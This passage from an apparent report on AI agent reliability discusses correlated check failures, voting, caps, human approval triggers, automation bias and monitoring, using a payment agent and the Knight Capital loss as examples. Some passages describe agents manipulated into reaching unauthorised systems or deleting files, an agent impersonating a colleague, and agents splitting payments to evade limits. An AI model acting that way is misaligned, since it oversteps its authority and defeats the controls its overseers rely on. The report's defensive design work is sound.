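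The beta-factor model is crude because it treats the two checks as equally good and assumes that a common cause defeats both every time. Nobody knows β in advance either. The guidance in IEC 61508 leads to values of up to about 10% for a pair of sensors, but there is no reason to expect the same from language models. The company can instead measure the joint miss rate directly by running both checks on 300 payments that it knows are wrong and counting how many get past both. If no more than eight do, it can claim with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 5%. The wrong payments should come from the agent's own past errors wherever possible, because errors that testers invent may be easier to spot.

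### Programs written separately

The idea of relying on separate authors is older than language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently and a vote decides which output to use. The best-known test of whether such programs fail independently is reported in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work among themselves. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more.

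Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once. About 127 joint failures would be expected if the programs had failed independently, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Inexperience didn't explain everything either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

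Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded only that calculations that assume the versions fail independently overstate the reliability of such systems, and it allowed that the method could still be useful.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs calculated the circle that runs through three points, when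 the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake turned up across different agents, models and languages.

A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, though more than half of the 387 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged 173. Voting is very effective against one bad program among good ones but much less so against a mistake that most voters share, and the worst trio failed 419 times.

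Two checks can also fail together without any identifiable common cause, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the mathematics in 1985. Suppose 90% of wrong payments are easy to recognise and each check misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each check misses 55%. Each check then misses 10% overall. Even if the two are independent on every individual payment, they jointly miss about 3.3% of the errors instead of 1%, and nearly all of those are hard cases. A company that tests a check on easy errors will therefore overestimate how independent it is.

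### Errors that language models share

Buying the second model from another company may not be enough to avoid common causes of failure. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions and a smaller set of job applications. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, but so did accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. A company that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get two that tend to make the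 same mistakes.

The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value for β. It can help estimate how many of the payment agent's errors a check would miss. Suppose the second model reads each invoice afresh and a program compares the two totals. An error gets through only if both models produce the same wrong total, because any difference raises an alarm. If the second model also misreads 30% of the invoices that the agent misreads (an illustrative figure), and the two agree in 60% of those cases, the check misses 18% of the agent's errors. The models would probably agree less often on invoices, because they give free answers instead of choosing from a few options.

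Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as correct. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own maker, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models. This is another reason for testers to check a sample of the marks a model gives by hand.

Later work confirms that the maker's name is a poor guide to which models will fail together, and offers a better one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models in pairs. They used a compression program that exploits repeated patterns to measure how similar the models' answers to open questions were as text, then counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, correcting for chance. The excess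 of shared errors was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, among the least similar. Similarity of meaning predicted almost nothing. The compression measure is only a weak predictor for any particular pair, with a rank correlation of −0.22, and the study used models without tools. A company can use the measure to shortlist models before testing them on its own errors.

High confidence doesn't reveal shared errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two providers all gave wrong answers to 6 of 46 difficult science questions. When models from both providers chose the same wrong answer, they chose it consistently over repeated runs. The sample is tiny, and the excess of shared errors was not statistically significant. Agreement across providers makes an answer more likely to be right, though by less than it would if the models were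 independent, so the paper's warning that it is "not evidence of correctness" goes a little too far.

Changing what the checker sees may catch more errors than changing which model does the checking. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. They concluded that a separate judge that reads this unused evidence could have caught many of the failures. An AI model annotated the runs, and nobody tested such a judge, so the design is plausible but unproven. For payments, it suggests giving the second model the supplier's statement and the delivery record, but not the agent's explanation of why the payment is correct.

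### Voting over a million steps

A company can also run the same model several times and take the majority answer, which reduces random errors. If an agent fails at random on one invoice in ten, a majority of three runs is wrong at most 2.8% of the time and a majority of five at most 0.9%. Voting doesn't help with systematic errors, such as misreading every credit note, because every run gives the same wrong amount.

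*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks without a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system prompted gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

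If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case, the chance that the right answer gets ahead by k votes is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong (a round figure for illustration) and a move needs a lead of three votes to be chosen, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion, so the system solves the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, its chance of success would be practically zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method can handle such long tasks.

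The result depends on how small and clear the steps were. Each answer was a single move and the resulting position, so a program could tell whether two votes matched exactly. Two runs that each make many decisions before the vote rarely match in every detail, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per run. The prompt also contained a correct strategy and the position of every disk, so the model only had to follow instructions. Because the right moves were known, the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample and use it to choose the lead.

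The formula also holds only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, more votes make it more certain to win. A few moves in the puzzle were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded badly formatted or very long answers because these often came from muddled reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

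These conditions hold when the payment agent reads the total, date and account number on an invoice, because these are short and exact, and the company can measure the error rate on old invoices. Voting is less reliable for deciding whether an email about a new bank account is genuine, because ten runs that read the same convincing forgery may all accept it. The vote must also come before the action, because three runs with access to the bank would pay the invoice three times. This problem did not arise in the puzzle, where the moves existed only as text.

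### An imperfect agent as an extra layer

The checks so far apply to an agent's work, but an agent can also check a person's work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues for considering this arrangement. It responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of whether AI models recognise laboratory hazards, whose makers concluded that current models are unsafe for such work because they don't exceed 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that this treats the model as if it worked alone. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards, an AI assistant notices 70%, and their errors are unrelated, both miss only 20% × 30%, or 6%. With a tired researcher who notices 50%, they both miss 15%. Radpour expects the errors to be largely unrelated because people overlook hazards out of fatigue and routine, which don't affect a model.

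Those figures assume complete independence, although Radpour acknowledges that the errors may be correlated and that people have to act on the warnings. Without that assumption, the joint miss rate is the assistant's 30% multiplied by the share of its missed hazards that the researcher also misses. If that share is 20%, the pair misses 6% of hazards, and if it is 50%, the pair misses 15%. At two thirds, the pair misses 20%, the same as the researcher alone. The assistant therefore adds safety as long as people overlook less than two thirds of the hazards it misses, so the argument holds even with a good deal of correlation.

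An assistant helps less if people take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong and stop looking. Radpour calls such correlated errors the most dangerous case, but doesn't measure how often they occur. The paper cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. It also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. If miss rates multiplied, the pair would detect more errors than either alone, so the meta-analysis is a reason to measure the pair's miss rate instead of calculating it from the individual rates.

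The payment company could leave payments to its clerks and have the agent check them. The clerks pay 150 invoices wrongly each year. An agent that catches 70% of those errors would leave 45, which is within the limit of 50. But the margin is thin. If the clerks became less careful and made 170 errors, 51 would get through. This is still an attractive first use for a company that doesn't yet trust its agent with the bank credentials, because a bad agent can waste the clerks' time but can't send money.

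### Limiting and undoing the damage

Some errors will get past every check, and caps limit what those can cost. On a normal day the agent pays €480,000. If the bank refuses to send more than €600,000 a day, an agent that releases the same batch twice can send only €120,000 too much. The number of payments and the amount sent to a newly changed account each need their own cap. Caps don't stop scattered small errors. If staff have to raise the cap at every busy month-end, they will soon do it without asking why, so it is better to set a higher cap for those days in advance.

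Delayed execution holds a payment for a fixed time before the bank sends it. The hold gives slow checks time to catch errors before the money leaves, but it prevents nothing without those checks. For example, with a one-day hold, an overnight reconciliation finds a duplicate batch while the company can still cancel it. Tax payments and other urgent items need an earlier start so that the hold doesn't make them late.

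Rollback restores an earlier state of the data, as Replit's snapshots did. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, advises recording what changed, when, which agent changed it and who relied on it next. The record of who relied on it matters because restoring yesterday's supplier file doesn't correct payments the agent has already made using today's version.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent itself would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the problem was a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. In one case, an agent couldn't find a colleague in the company chat, so it renamed the account it was using to that colleague's name, sent its question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent would have ended the waiting but left the account with the wrong name.

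A restored agent may also repeat payments it has already made, and the company can then only ask for the money back. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a unique key to each request, so the bank can recognise a repeat. But an agent rewrites its request each time, so a key calculated from the wording may no longer match, as Wang and colleagues point out. The company should have a separate program build the key from the supplier number and the invoice number, and keep the record of completed payments where rolling back the agent can't erase it.

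A manual fallback lets staff keep paying invoices if the agent stops or the company has to switch it off. They may have to pay 400 invoices by hand within two days. At five minutes each, that takes 33 hours, so the company needs three clerks. The clerks need their own bank credentials and a list of debts that they can open while the agent's systems are down. They also need practice, because people forget procedures they never use and the procedures go out of date. The company could have them process a full day's invoices by hand every quarter and use their error rate to keep the human benchmark current.

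### What redundancy costs

A second check at €1 per payment costs €556 for each error it stops if the two checks fail independently, as assumed earlier. If 20% of the misses share a cause, the cost rises to about €680, and if 60% do, to about €1,300. With an assumed loss of €2,000 per error, the check saves more than it costs in all three cases, even the one in which the company still fails to meet its target.

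False alarms become a bigger problem with each added check. Suppose each check stops 5% of correct payments, or 2,450 a year. The first check also stops 900 wrong ones, so about one alarm in four is real. The second check stops at most 90 wrong payments but raises about as many false alarms as the first, so only about one alarm in 28 is real. A clerk who has released 27 good payments in a row is likely to release the next one too. If people learn to ignore alarms, they will also miss hazards, so false alarms are more serious than Radpour suggests in treating them as mere friction compared with missed hazards. The remedy is to limit later checks to payments where an error would cost the most.

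Adding parts also adds points of failure. If every payment has to pass through four services that each work 99% of the time, independently of one another, all four work only 96% of the time, which means about ten working days a year without payments. The company must also decide what happens when a check crashes. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of 58 failed runs, a provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. For payments, the safe default is to leave an invoice unpaid and alert somebody if its check wasn't completed. A checker should also have no permission to pay or to edit files, because that would give fraudsters a second system to attack.

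People take less care when they know another check comes later, and budgets rarely account for this. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors and fail independently. If the people running each check neglect it a little because the other exists, and both miss rates rise to 25%, the joint miss rate goes from 1% to 6.25%. This is about as bad as if the miss rates had stayed at 10% but 60% of the misses had a shared cause. The people who build the agent may also become less careful and accept an error rate of 4% because they expect the checks to catch the errors.

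The company can detect this only by measuring each check separately. Once a month, someone can feed a few known errors directly into each check, bypassing the agent and using test accounts so that no money moves, and report the miss rate to the person responsible for that check. A fall in the number of errors at the end of the process isn't enough evidence, because one check may have stopped working while another still catches the errors it misses.

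## Deciding where a person must approve

If the payment agent's two automated checks share 60% of their misses, they let through 62 wrong payments a year, 12 more than the company can accept. A person could catch some of these, but nobody can carefully review 50,000 payments. The company therefore has to decide which actions must wait for a person's approval, which a person only monitors, and which someone reviews later.

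### Approval, supervision and review

At an approval point, which practitioners call a human in the loop, the agent must wait for a person to approve an action before taking it. Under supervision, or a human on the loop, the agent carries on unless a person stops it. In a review, a person examines the action after it has taken effect. If the person is absent, a payment that requires approval is held, while one that is only supervised goes through.

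Approval suits actions that nobody can reliably undo, if those actions can wait. Supervision works only if a person can react before the damage becomes too large. The company's limit for a single cause of error allows 100 wrong payments. At 200 invoices a day, the supervisor has half a day to read an alarm and phone somebody, but at 200 an hour, the supervisor has only 30 minutes. If the alarm takes ten minutes to go off, the supervisor takes 15 to understand it and the bank takes five to block the agent, no time is left. Review is enough when the company can still correct an error at little cost after finding it.

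| Action | Tier | Can the company undo it? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a supplier's bank details | High | Nobody can count on it | Approval of every change, if the agent may make them at all |
| Releasing a day's batch | High | Only if suppliers cooperate | Approval of selected payments, supervision of the rest |
| Reading an invoice | Medium | Yes | Supervision through alarms |
| Finding a delivery record | Low | Yes | Review of a sample |

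Some actions are both urgent and hard to undo. Suppose an agent suspects that a criminal has taken over a supplier's mailbox. Deleting the supplier's record would be drastic, but waiting until Monday for approval could be expensive. The agent can suspend payments to that supplier and then ask a person what to do next. If no temporary step is available, a person has to approve limits on the agent's actions in advance, and software has to enforce them when the agent acts.

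A supervisor also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent. For example, withdrawing its bank credentials works even if it ignores messages. Staff should test this on an ordinary working day, because an untested method may not work.

### The Financial Stability Board's final wording

Under the Financial Stability Board's final guidance of 15 October 2026, firms should set their own clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA. InfoCom reports that the intensity of oversight should reflect the materiality and risk of the use, and how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and exposure.

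The June draft's suggested approval thresholds for transactions are easy to enforce, but they cover only actions that involve an amount. According to DIGIT, the final report includes a case study in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files, which a €10,000 threshold would not have stopped.

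The board also dropped its comparison of agents with "synthetic employees". The draft had offered the comparison only as an option for firms adapting their HR controls, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), although later news reports made it sound like an instruction. The board attributed its stronger wording on agents in general to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in the technology, and the technology's distinct risks and controls. The sentence that replaced the comparison, as quoted by CNA, suggests a more specific reason for dropping it, which is that agents reason differently from humans and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

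A clerk who needs approval for payments above €10,000 knows that splitting a €12,000 invoice into two payments defeats the purpose of the limit. But an agent with the goal of paying every invoice on time may split the payment to get around the limit. Managers also raise an employee's limit after a good year, but an agent's past performance is weak evidence of how it will perform once the provider has replaced the model.

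The comparison with an employee is still partly useful, because an agent should also have its own identity and only the authority its job requires. In its response to the draft, JPMorganChase lists both among its practices for governing agents, along with escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions.

### Choosing the triggers

The payment company can start with five triggers. The thresholds and counts are illustrative.

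| Trigger | Rule | Payments a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | More than €10,000 to one supplier within a week | 900 |
| New counterparty | First payment to a supplier, or to an account changed in the past 60 days | 700 |
| Irreversible step | A payment method that the bank can't recall | 200 |
| Low confidence | Two separate readings of the invoice disagree | 500 |
| Unusual pattern | More than twice the supplier's usual amount, or an extra invoice that month | 600 |

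If 400 payments meet two of the triggers, a person must approve 2,500 payments a year, or ten each working day. The amount rule adds up a week's payments so that splitting an invoice doesn't get around it. The confidence rule uses disagreement between two readings, which a program can detect, because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence predicts their failures poorly.

An approval rule can also combine triggers. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology executive at MongoDB, says a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgement. If the company paying the invoices has too many alerts, it could require approval for new suppliers only above €500, though a fraudster who learns the rule will send invoices for €490. The weekly total and the cap on payments to new accounts then have to limit the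 loss.

A separate program, not the agent, should decide whether a trigger applies and hold the payment if one does. A forged invoice might include a false statement that the finance director has already approved it, and the agent might believe this. Ramasamy proposes "Action Authority Envelopes", technically enforced limits beyond which an agent needs approval. Any agents that it starts must inherit the same limits. Otherwise, the payment agent could pass a blocked payment to a helper that has no limit.

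Each approval should apply to one payment, with a specific supplier, account and amount, and should lapse if any of these changes. The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. For invoices, the safe choice is to keep holding the payment and alert a deputy after a few hours. If the system instead approves automatically after a deadline, staff are only supervising, because the payment goes through unless someone stops it. This usually happens when staff are busiest.

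Once a quarter, the company should count how many payments each trigger stopped and how many of those were wrong. If a trigger stopped 900 payments and none were wrong, its threshold probably needs to be higher. The exception is a trigger that guards against a rare, very large loss, which would be expected to go a year without stopping a wrong payment. The random checks described under monitoring must also continue, because only they reveal errors in payments that no trigger stopped.

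### Experiments with people who check AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly only 20% of the time, and even the most experienced did so only 46% of the time.

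Training people about AI does not remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had at least 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group saw recommendations without planted errors and scored 85% on average. The other saw serious errors in three of the six cases and scored 73%. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, accuracy on the affected ones fell by roughly 24 percentage points. The FSB draft sensibly recommends teaching all staff to recognise automation bias, but the trial suggests that a company shouldn't count on such training to prevent it.

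*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 participants that tested ways to help people detect wrong AI suggestions. Some designs made people think before they relied on the AI, for example by showing its suggestion only after they had made their own decision. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these designs than when they simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. But they liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses its approval screen by asking staff which they prefer may pick a poor one.

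Reviewers may also approve more errors when refusing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who favoured it. Many approval screens also make refusing harder, by asking for one click to approve and a long form to refuse. The payment company should let the reviewer refuse with one click and have somebody else work out the correction.

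None of these participants was paying invoices, and comparing an account number with a supplier file is easier than diagnosing a disease, so payment reviewers may well catch more errors than the doctors did. But half of the doctors' cases contained an error, and a payment reviewer will see errors far less often.

### Rare errors and long queues

If clerks reviewed every payment after the automated checks, they would encounter 62 errors in 50,000, about one in 800. A clerk who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time. Because careful reading so rarely turns up an error, even conscientious people begin to expect that the next payment is fine.

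Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed a similar effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). People searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Some of these misses were slips of the finger. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), most of the effect disappeared. In later experiments with harder pictures, such as simulated baggage, many misses remained even with corrections. The payment company can still easily add a similar correction by giving approvers ten minutes to withdraw an approval before the bank receives it.

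High volume also leaves reviewers short of time. At six minutes per payment, reviewing all 50,000 takes 5,000 hours a year, or 20 hours every working day, which is the work of about three clerks. If the company assigns only one, that clerk will have about two and a half minutes per payment and will start skipping the supplier's statement, then the delivery record, while the log still shows 200 approvals a day.

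Reviewing 5% of payments takes 250 hours a year, or about one hour a day, which one careful person can do. The benefit depends on which payments that person sees. A random 5% would contain about three of the 62 remaining errors. If the reviewer catches 75% of the errors they see, they need to see at least 16 to remove 12 and reach the limit of 50. The triggers therefore need to select about a quarter of the remaining errors within that 5% of payments. If they select 25 errors, the reviewer sees one error in every 100 payments instead of one in every 800, catches about 19 and leaves 43.

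### What oversight costs

At €40 an hour, a six-minute review costs €4. Reviewing everything would cost €200,000 a year, more than the €150,000 in wages that automation was earlier assumed to save. Reviewing 5% would cost €10,000.

In his letter to The Business Times, Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent, while tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for, accounted for 20 to 25%. These figures are second-hand and cover a single agent, and Pan names neither the McKinsey publication nor the bank. They also exclude the cost of building the agent and of any errors that oversight prevents.

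The payment example shows how easily such a share can vary. Each payment costs €0.20 in computing, at the price assumed for test runs. If people review every payment, oversight makes up 95% of the combined cost. If they review 5%, it makes up half. A share of 70 to 75% would mean reviewing 12 to 15% of payments. If computing became ten times cheaper, oversight at the 5% level would rise from half of the cost to 91%, even though spending on reviewers stayed the same. A high percentage therefore doesn't show that the company is wasting money. The company should compare the €10,000 it spends on review with the losses that the reviewer prevents. Nineteen errors at €2,000 each come to €38,000, which is more than the review costs.

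Pan's practical advice is better supported than the statistic. He suggests banks gather evidence on where human intervention catches material problems, where it changes the agent's proposal, and where it only adds delay. He also accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

The number of payments a reviewer refuses doesn't show how many errors they miss. A low number could mean that the agent makes few errors or that the reviewer has stopped reading. To tell these apart, the company can plant known errors, as it does to test the automated checks. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags.

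Suppose the company plants 200 wrong payments in a year and the reviewer catches 150, or 75%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200)

This gives an interval of about 69 to 81%. A reviewer at the bottom of the range would catch 17 of the 25 real errors in the queue, leaving 45 wrong payments in total, and one at the top would leave 42. Both results are within the limit, so the company doesn't need a more precise measurement. Twenty planted errors would have given an interval of about 56 to 94%, which is too wide to be much help. Checking the 200 planted errors took the reviewer 20 hours, at six minutes each.

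The planted errors should look like any other payment in the queue, and a separate program must block any that the reviewer approves. The company should also report the results by type of error, because someone who catches nearly every wrong amount may miss most forged accounts. With 50 planted errors of one type, a catch rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

A reviewer who refuses every payment would catch all 200 errors, so the company also has to count refusals of correct payments. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of these, about 124 suppliers a year wait longer for no reason. Reviewers will gradually start refusing too many payments if managers punish every missed error. It is fairer, and probably more accurate, to tell staff that the queue contains planted errors and to use the results first to improve the screen, the workload and the triggers.

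Planting errors raises the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people find more errors when errors are common. The 200 planted errors increase the share of wrong payments in the queue from 1% to about 8%. The measured 75% therefore applies only while the planting continues, which is a reason to continue it. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with immediate feedback, improved detection when targets became rare again, although people also raised more false alarms, so reviewers should be told immediately whether they caught each planted error.

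### What reviewers need

A reviewer needs evidence from sources other than the agent. For a payment to a new account, this means the invoice, the order, the delivery record and a note of the phone call that confirmed the account number. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, the reviewer can judge whether the summary is plausible but not whether it is true. The agent's recommendation can appear after the reviewer has made a first decision, as in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

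The staffing plan has to include time for reviews. If triggers send 20 payments a day to someone with one free hour, the company has unintentionally halved the time for each review. It should add reviewer hours or change the triggers, and keep the surplus payments on hold in the meantime. A sudden fall in the average time per approval is a useful warning, but a long time on the screen may only mean that the reviewer was away.

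The reviewer must also be able to do the task. Someone who has never matched an invoice to an order won't notice what is missing. This becomes harder to ensure as agents take over the work people used to learn from. DIGIT lists the loss of workforce skills among the risks in the final report. The quarterly day when staff pay invoices by hand helps if the reviewers take part.

Finally, a reviewer's refusal should stand until someone with equal or greater authority, whose own project does not benefit, overrules it in writing. A reviewer who must defend every refusal to an impatient purchasing manager will soon refuse only the obvious cases. If a payment needs two signatures, the second person should decide before seeing the first person's decision. Otherwise, the second person may sign only because they trust the first.

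### Automated monitoring and accountable people

People can't follow every step of a fast agent. This limit shaped the June draft's recommendations on oversight, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Software can examine every payment within seconds and doesn't get bored. At €0.20 per payment, a monitoring model could check all 50,000 for €10,000 a year, the same price as one person checking 5% of them. The person catches 19 of the 62 remaining errors, so the model would do better if it caught more than about 30%. It might not, because two automated checks have already missed these errors and a third model may share their weaknesses. The company can find out by testing the model on past errors that both checks missed.

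A better detection rate isn't always enough to decide whether a person must approve a decision. Someone who is refused a loan may want to explain circumstances that aren't in the records, and somebody must have the authority to change the answer. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many cases where a fully automated decision affects them significantly. The payment company has a similar problem, on a smaller scale, when it considers cutting off a supplier that depends on it. An agent can collect the evidence, but a manager should listen to the supplier and make the decision.

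Accountability does not require a person to approve every action. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. A finance director can answer for 50,000 payments by setting the limits, choosing the triggers, reading the test results and stopping the agent if the results get worse. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also leaves responsibility with the firm. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026), the regulator's examples of good and poor practice also apply to AI tools that only support staff decisions, so adding human approval doesn't take a tool outside their scope.

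Requiring a person's approval can make accountability worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. A clerk who approves 200 payments a day based on the agent's summary is in this position. If one of the payments is fraudulent, the clerk can be blamed for approving it, even though managers set a pace that made the fraud almost impossible to notice.

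For the payment agent, software should therefore monitor every payment and be able to hold any of them, but not to release one that requires approval. A person should decide on the ten payments a day that meet a trigger. If the company can't give that person enough time and evidence to review them properly, it should reduce what the agent may do, because the approvals would provide no protection.

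## Applying the steps to payments and trading

If the payment agent repeats an error, it takes half a day to get 100 payments wrong, which gives a supervisor time to react. In trading, software can endanger a firm before anyone works out what is wrong. This happened on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. An AI agent with access to money needs most of the safeguards that Knight lacked, even though Knight's software was not an AI agent.

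### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight used a router, a program that split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. Over several days in late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

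The eighth server still held code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on. When the first orders for the new service arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders even after the customers' orders were full.

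In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight now held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Its trading also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price shifted by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

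Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarms and lagged behind when trading was heavy. While the router was still trading, engineers tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

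Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the action as its first under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders.

### A limit that can stop the orders

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, and at that rate it would have reached a $20 million loss limit in about two minutes. But nobody could have measured the loss at the time, because it depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. A limit on position size is easier to enforce, because a program can add up the trades as they happen. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, and it lost about 7% of that. At the same ratio, a $20 million loss corresponds to positions of about $290 million.

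Knight did have a much lower limit of $2 million on the account in which the unwanted positions collected. At the average rate, the positions would have passed it in less than a second. The limit had no effect because nobody had connected it to the program that sent the orders.

A cap on each order would have been little help, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Comparing the router's output with its input would have revealed the fault almost at once, because the router was making about 19,000 trades for every customer order. The SEC cited this comparison as an example of the controls Knight lacked. For the payment agent, a separate program can compare the number of payments sent with the number of invoices received.

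Knight also lacked instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the orders continued. A firm should disconnect first and diagnose afterwards, and the person on duty needs the authority to disconnect without anyone else's approval. The failed fix also shows that reverting to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works with the rest of the current system. If the payment company returns to last month's model but keeps this month's prompt and tools, it runs an untested combination.

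Knight already had a reason to look for such gaps after a smaller accident in October 2011. One of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday. Knight corrected that fault but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

The comparison with AI agents only partly holds. Knight's router followed fixed code, so retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter in a single run, whereas an agent can pass a hundred runs and fail the next. The router also couldn't look for a way around a limit, but an agent might, by splitting an order or using another account it can reach.

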